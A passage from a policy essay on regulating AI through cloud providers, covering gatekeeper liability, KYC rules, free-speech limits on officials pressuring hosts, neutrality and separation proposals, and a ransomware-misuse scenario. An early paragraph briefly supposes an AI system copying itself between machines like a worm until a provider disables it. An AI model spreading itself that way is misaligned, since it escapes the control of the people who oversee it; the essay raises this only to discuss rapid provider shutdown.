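Regulating through providers appeals to governments partly because there are so few providers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), which proposes federal legislation, compares the cloud market with two American industries. The cloud market is about as concentrated as air travel, where the three largest airlines have 63 per cent of the market, and much more concentrated than commercial banking, where the top three banks have 35 per cent.

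Providers also keep records that regulators could use to check AI developers' claims. Heim and colleagues point out that governments often have to rely on developers' own reports, and that developers have growing reasons to hide unwelcome results. If a developer declared a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but its host had billed it for enough chip time to perform five times as many, a regulator with both figures could question the discrepancy.

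A provider can also act much faster than a regulator. Heim and colleagues give the extreme example of an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine like a computer worm. The provider could disable it at once, while waiting even a day for a court might take too long. The provider could also close the account of a customer who lives abroad and gave a false name, whom no regulator could find and fine.

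Banks already do similar work under international standards against money laundering, which require them to keep records, verify identities and stop suspicious payments. *The New Gatekeepers* argues that using firms as enforcers is a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that poor design would create "unaccountable authority".

### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman thought the law should make gatekeepers responsible for other people's misconduct only when four conditions are met. The misconduct must be serious, and ordinary penalties must be unable to deter it. Gatekeepers must lack enough reason to prevent it on their own. They must be able to stop wrongdoers reliably, even if the wrongdoers could turn to other suppliers. The law must also be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

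Ordinary penalties deter a large AI developer, which has assets to seize and a reputation to protect, but they don't deter a ransomware gang. In making the case for using providers, Heim and colleagues focus on frontier developers because there are few of them, which keeps the burden on providers low. But a regulator can already find and fine those developers. The customers it can't find tend to be small, and a provider will struggle to identify them too.

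Providers do seem to lack enough incentive to act alone, since most of their known refusals followed bad press or pressure from business partners.

Providers can reliably stop only wrongdoers who need hundreds of chips, and only if the law applies to every large provider. Heim and colleagues add that other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or the work would move there.

Checking the identity of a customer who wants 1,000 chips costs very little compared with the value of the contract. Detecting misuse is harder. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), a paper on ways AI improves other than through better models, concludes that unusually heavy inference, for example by someone using AI to search software for vulnerabilities, might not stand out to a provider. The provider would then have to read prompts and answers, which costs more and intrudes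 on every customer it checks.

Kraakman's conditions therefore support identity checks and record-keeping for large customers, but give much less support to making hosts liable for whatever their customers' models do.

### Five objections and their replies

Cloud companies may want to favour or harm particular customers. Ramzanali notes that the hyperscalers' parent companies are suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the businesses that rent from them. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, a short version of his argument, cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that hyperscalers gave large companies they had invested in priority over smaller start-ups for scarce chips.

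One reply is that a cloud company that falsely accused a customer would lose money and trust, especially if it had invested in that customer, as Amazon has in Anthropic. This is fairly convincing for large customers. But a provider can also favour a developer it partly owns by overlooking a safety problem there, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

Providers also have a reason to block too much, because they bear some of a service's risk but get little of its benefit. Suppose a host makes $500 a month from the tenants' chatbot and faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of a lawsuit that would cost it $1 million. The expected cost of a lawsuit is $1,000 a month, so the host would be better off closing the account, even if the chatbot saves tenants $50,000 a month in unlawful rent.

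The law could change this calculation by protecting hosts from liability if they follow a set procedure. It would also need to deal with the opposite problem, because a host that earns $50 million a month from a customer will tolerate a much larger risk. Left to themselves, providers will probably be too strict with small customers and too lenient with big ones.

Banking shows what happens when the law punishes firms for missing something but not for blocking too much. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators could follow up individually. Some banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer businesses because checking them properly costs more than they bring in. The record in finance is more mixed than *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests. The paper, which proposes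 international controls that could pause AI development, describes know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute, which would make providers establish who their customers are, as a natural extension of KYC's success in finance.

Surveillance is a serious worry for customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study by supporters of compute regulation, accepts that reports on customers' computing could reveal private information or trade secrets. Heim and colleagues reply that the basic usage records they want to rely on are not confidential. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, might eventually let customers prove facts about a model without showing it to the host.

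These replies work for questions about size and identity, but they don't help a provider decide whether a model is dangerous, because a harmless model and a harmful one of the same size produce much the same bill. Providers know less about how dangerous their customers' systems are when they respect those customers' privacy more, so a law that protects privacy shouldn't also expect providers to judge danger.

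New rules could also protect the largest providers from competition. A compliance team costing $2 million a year would take 5 per cent of the revenue of a small AI cloud with sales of $40 million, but about a thousandth of 1 per cent of Amazon's cloud revenue. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their proposal covers only customers whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Actual rules may cover much smaller customers. Commerce's November 2026 limit, for example, is about 760 H100s, which would cost roughly $1.1 million a month to rent at $2 per chip-hour.

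The last objection is that a provider has no general duty to hear from a customer before cutting off its service. Defenders of providers reply that a hearing would give an attacker time to finish the attack, and that customers who want more protection can negotiate for it. Only large customers can negotiate such terms, as OpenAI did with CoreWeave.

American copyright law lets a host act on a complaint before hearing from the user. If someone complains that a user has uploaded a pirated film, the host removes it and tells the user. If the user objects, the host must put the film back after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant goes to court. A host that doesn't do this loses its protection against a lawsuit from the user. Congress could adapt this procedure to AI models, perhaps with shorter deadlines.

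### When an official leans on a provider

The US Constitution's guarantees of free speech and due process restrict governments, not private companies. Courts treat a company's decision as the government's only in narrow circumstances, such as when officials coerced the company. When Amazon suspended Parler in 2021, Parler couldn't claim that Amazon had violated its constitutional right to free speech. It sued instead over its contract, antitrust law and interference with its business.

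The law is different if an official uses a company to punish a speaker. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. After a 2018 mass shooting at a Florida school, she published letters encouraging these companies to reconsider their ties with gun-rights groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA) also alleged that she had privately told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook other violations if it stopped insuring such groups.

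The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission had pressured distributors not to carry certain books. She wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly".

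Officials may still argue with companies in public or in private. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) says courts must distinguish attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce". In *Vullo* the justices considered the official's tone, her power over the company, whether she mentioned any consequences, and whether the company felt threatened. The power factor would weigh against a commerce secretary who calls a cloud company about a customer, because the company may need his department's permission to rent out chips abroad.

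An official can also act against a company's dealings with a customer if those dealings break the law. Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States* quotes the Court's statement that Vullo could pursue violations of state insurance law, but not to punish the NRA's speech. Since motive matters, an official who asked a host to drop a model because it helped burglars would be in a much stronger legal position than one who asked because its developer had criticised the president.

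The Pentagon dispute of February 2026 resembled *Vullo* more than the Fable 5 directive did, because officials pressured Anthropic's business partners and a judge found that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its views. The Fable 5 directive, issued in June, went directly to the developer and concerned a security flaw.

*Vullo* may be a weak deterrent to officials. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, the court granted Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law (*NRA v. Vullo Opinion*, 2025). Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) reports that the judges relied on the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against a company and infringing its associate's speech. On 23 February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling,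 according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

Immunity doesn't prevent a court from ordering an official to stop. The Second Circuit considered whether the law was clear in 2018, so an official who does the same thing now will find it harder to claim that the law was unclear. Bloomberg Government's *The Supreme Court’s Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now*, a commentary critical of the Second Circuit, notes that courts have since cited *Vullo* in cases about speakers across the political spectrum.

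A customer who wanted to use *Vullo* would first have to prove that the official caused the refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a suit over social media moderation because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that officials, and not the platforms' own policies, were likely to blame. An AI developer would face the same problem, because its host could cite the acceptable use policy without mentioning the official's telephone call. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring providers to tell customers about government requests, with a delay for secret investigations.

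Courts also have not settled how far a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbot's output was speech. If other courts agree, officials could pressure hosts to drop a model without raising a First Amendment problem, unless the officials were punishing the views of the people behind it.

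A customer has more grounds to challenge a formal government order than a provider's voluntary refusal. The customer can ask a court whether the statute allows the order and whether the government followed a fair procedure, although export control law excludes many of these challenges. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that drug tests which railways carried out under federal rules counted as government searches. A law requiring hosts to inspect customers' prompts could therefore have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, but a host that inspected them under its own contract would not.

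Providers may have speech rights. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a social network's choices about what to show in its main feed. Amazon might raise a First Amendment objection to a law forcing it to list a model on Bedrock, because it chooses which models to offer there. The objection looks weaker for rented servers, since few people would think Amazon endorses whatever its customers run on them.

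### Proposals for binding providers

Supporters of mandatory KYC disagree about what it should cover. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that providers verify everyone who uses more than a set amount of compute, log what they do, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts to anyone unverified. Regulators would inspect the logs. Ramzanali's far narrower sample bill would require Commerce to finish its 2024 proposal on foreign customers within 90 days, but drop the reports on AI training. He cites critics who said those reports didn't address a proven risk and would be hard to administer. His version would help investigators trace hackers but wouldn't give the government information about models.

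Under a statutory order procedure, an agency would have to persuade a judge that a system met a legal standard of danger before hosts had to drop it. The bill that Anthropic drafted would use this kind of procedure against developers, and British courts can already issue orders to companies that support a harmful online service. American judges can also act before hearing both sides by issuing a temporary restraining order without notice. Such an order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the other side can ask to end it sooner.

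Critics could fairly say that judges know little about AI and that such a law would give a hostile administration another weapon. But the Commerce Department can already restrict a model by private letter. A public procedure before a judge would limit officials more, provided Congress also stopped them from using such letters to avoid it.

Neutrality rules would limit refusals by requiring providers to treat similar customers alike. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned discrimination by railways, and "net neutrality" rules later stopped broadband companies from blocking lawful content, until a court removed their legal basis in 2025. Ramzanali's bill would ban discrimination in access, price or quality among "similarly situated users" and require providers to publish their policies on denying service. A customer could sue for three times its losses and ask for an immediate injunction.

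The explanation of the bill says the bill protects customers who want "lawful and reasonable use", but its neutrality section leaves those words out. A host could argue that a customer whose model helps criminals isn't in a similar position to anyone else. That would be risky because the bill contains no exception for good-faith security suspensions. With triple damages at stake, a cautious host might leave a dangerous service running. Legislators could fix this by adding such an exception.

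Separating the ownership of cloud and AI businesses would remove the conflict of interest. Ramzanali's bill would give companies that rent out computing a year to part with any business that develops, sells or uses AI models for customers. Amazon would have to separate AWS from its own models, and Google would have to separate its cloud from Gemini. SpaceX, which sells cloud services and makes Grok, would have to choose between the two. Meta could keep running its models in its own data centres, because the bill exempts private computing.

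American law has required similar separations before. A 1906 statute stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, including coal, and other laws have kept banks out of unrelated businesses. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from separating a cloud business from its parent company, because some customers avoid a cloud owned by a competitor.

It is less clear whether Amazon would have to sell its stake in Anthropic. The bill also bans a "beneficial interest", which it defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Amazon's shares carry almost no votes, but as Anthropic's reseller it can see prices and terms, and a court might decide that this access counts as a beneficial interest. Forcing a sale would remove both Amazon's reason to be lenient with Anthropic and its strongest reason not to harm it.

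Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the organisation using an AI system should have the final say over the system's important actions. His argument is about model developers, but it applies at least as well to cloud hosts. He says a developer knows its model best but doesn't know a hospital's approval rules or a bank's contracts, and doesn't answer for the result. Giving the developer the final say would therefore be what he calls "authority without consequence". In his reading, American, Singaporean and Japanese guidance already places much of the responsibility on the organisations that deploy AI, while the EU places more of it on developers.

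Wang accepts that someone upstream should be able to block models with dangerous frontier capabilities. His proposal therefore mostly covers ordinary business decisions, such as whether an AI agent may pay an invoice or change a customer's record. It is a good rule for those decisions, because the organisation that approves a payment also loses the money if the payment is wrong.

### A credible report on a Friday evening

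Suppose a small company rents 64 H100s in Virginia from a cloud host and runs a modified open-weight model that 300 security firms use to test their clients' defences. On Friday evening, a hospital's security contractor sends logs to the host showing that a ransomware gang has been using the service to write working attack code. The logs look genuine, but the host can't see the company's prompts. The table shows what would happen under each design.

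| Design | Who decides | How fast | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contract, as today | The host | Minutes | The customer, through the host's own process if it has one, or by suing over the contract |
| KYC with reporting | The host; officials only receive a report | Minutes to suspend; days or weeks to report | As today; nobody can appeal against the report |
| Statutory order, with emergency suspension | The host for a few days, then a judge | Minutes to suspend; one or a few days for an order | The customer, the host or the agency, to a higher court |
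| Neutrality | The host, under its published policy | Minutes to days, as the host weighs the risk of a lawsuit | The customer, in federal court, for an injunction and triple damages |
| Separation | The host, without a rival model of its own | Minutes | As today |
| Final authority with the deployer | The customer | Whenever it chooses | Victims can only sue afterwards |

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would help the police more than the hospital. The host would know who its customer is, but the gang buys from that customer, and the rule might not require the host to identify the gang. If the rule copied American banking law, the host would usually have 30 days to file a report and couldn't tell the customer about it. Because 64 chips is a small order, a rule aimed at frontier training might not apply at all.

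Separation would make little difference here, because few hosts would care about competition from a small security tool. Giving the deployer the final say would be worse, since the company under suspicion would decide its own case while the hospital bore the harm. In this case, Wang's principle that authority should follow consequences is a reason not to let the deployer decide.

Neutrality would protect the customer from a careless host, but it could also slow the host down when speed matters. A judge asked for a court order would know little about the service, but a suspension by the host would give the agency's testers a weekend to examine the model. The judge could then order something narrower than a shutdown, such as requiring the company to expel the gang and verify its other users. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of shared ownership and control of AI, notes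 that a provider able to enforce export controls could also apply "graduated sanctions" under different governance. A host could start with a warning or a limit on use and suspend the customer only if that failed.

An order could also bind every host in the country. Without an order, the customer could copy its model to another provider before Monday, and the hospital would be no safer. But it would not stop the gang from running the model itself if it has a copy.

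Now suppose the report is false and a competitor forged the logs. Under today's standard terms, the 300 security firms lose their tool until the host changes its mind, and the host may have little reason to hurry. Under the order procedure, the suspension ends after a few days unless the agency finds evidence that convinces a judge. The neutrality rule would let the company sue for its losses, but a small company might run out of money before it won.

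Combining a short emergency power, a duty to give reasons and a deadline for a court order would handle both versions of the case better than any of the other designs alone. This would require a new statute and an agency with enough testers to work through a weekend. The statute would also need to cover large customers, whose contracts can forbid the emergency suspension that small customers have to accept.

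None of these designs gives the 300 security firms a right to be heard, although a sudden shutdown could leave their own clients exposed. A judge could consider them by letting verified users keep working for a few weeks while they find another tool. A host acting alone could do the same only if it knew who they were, and it probably doesn't.
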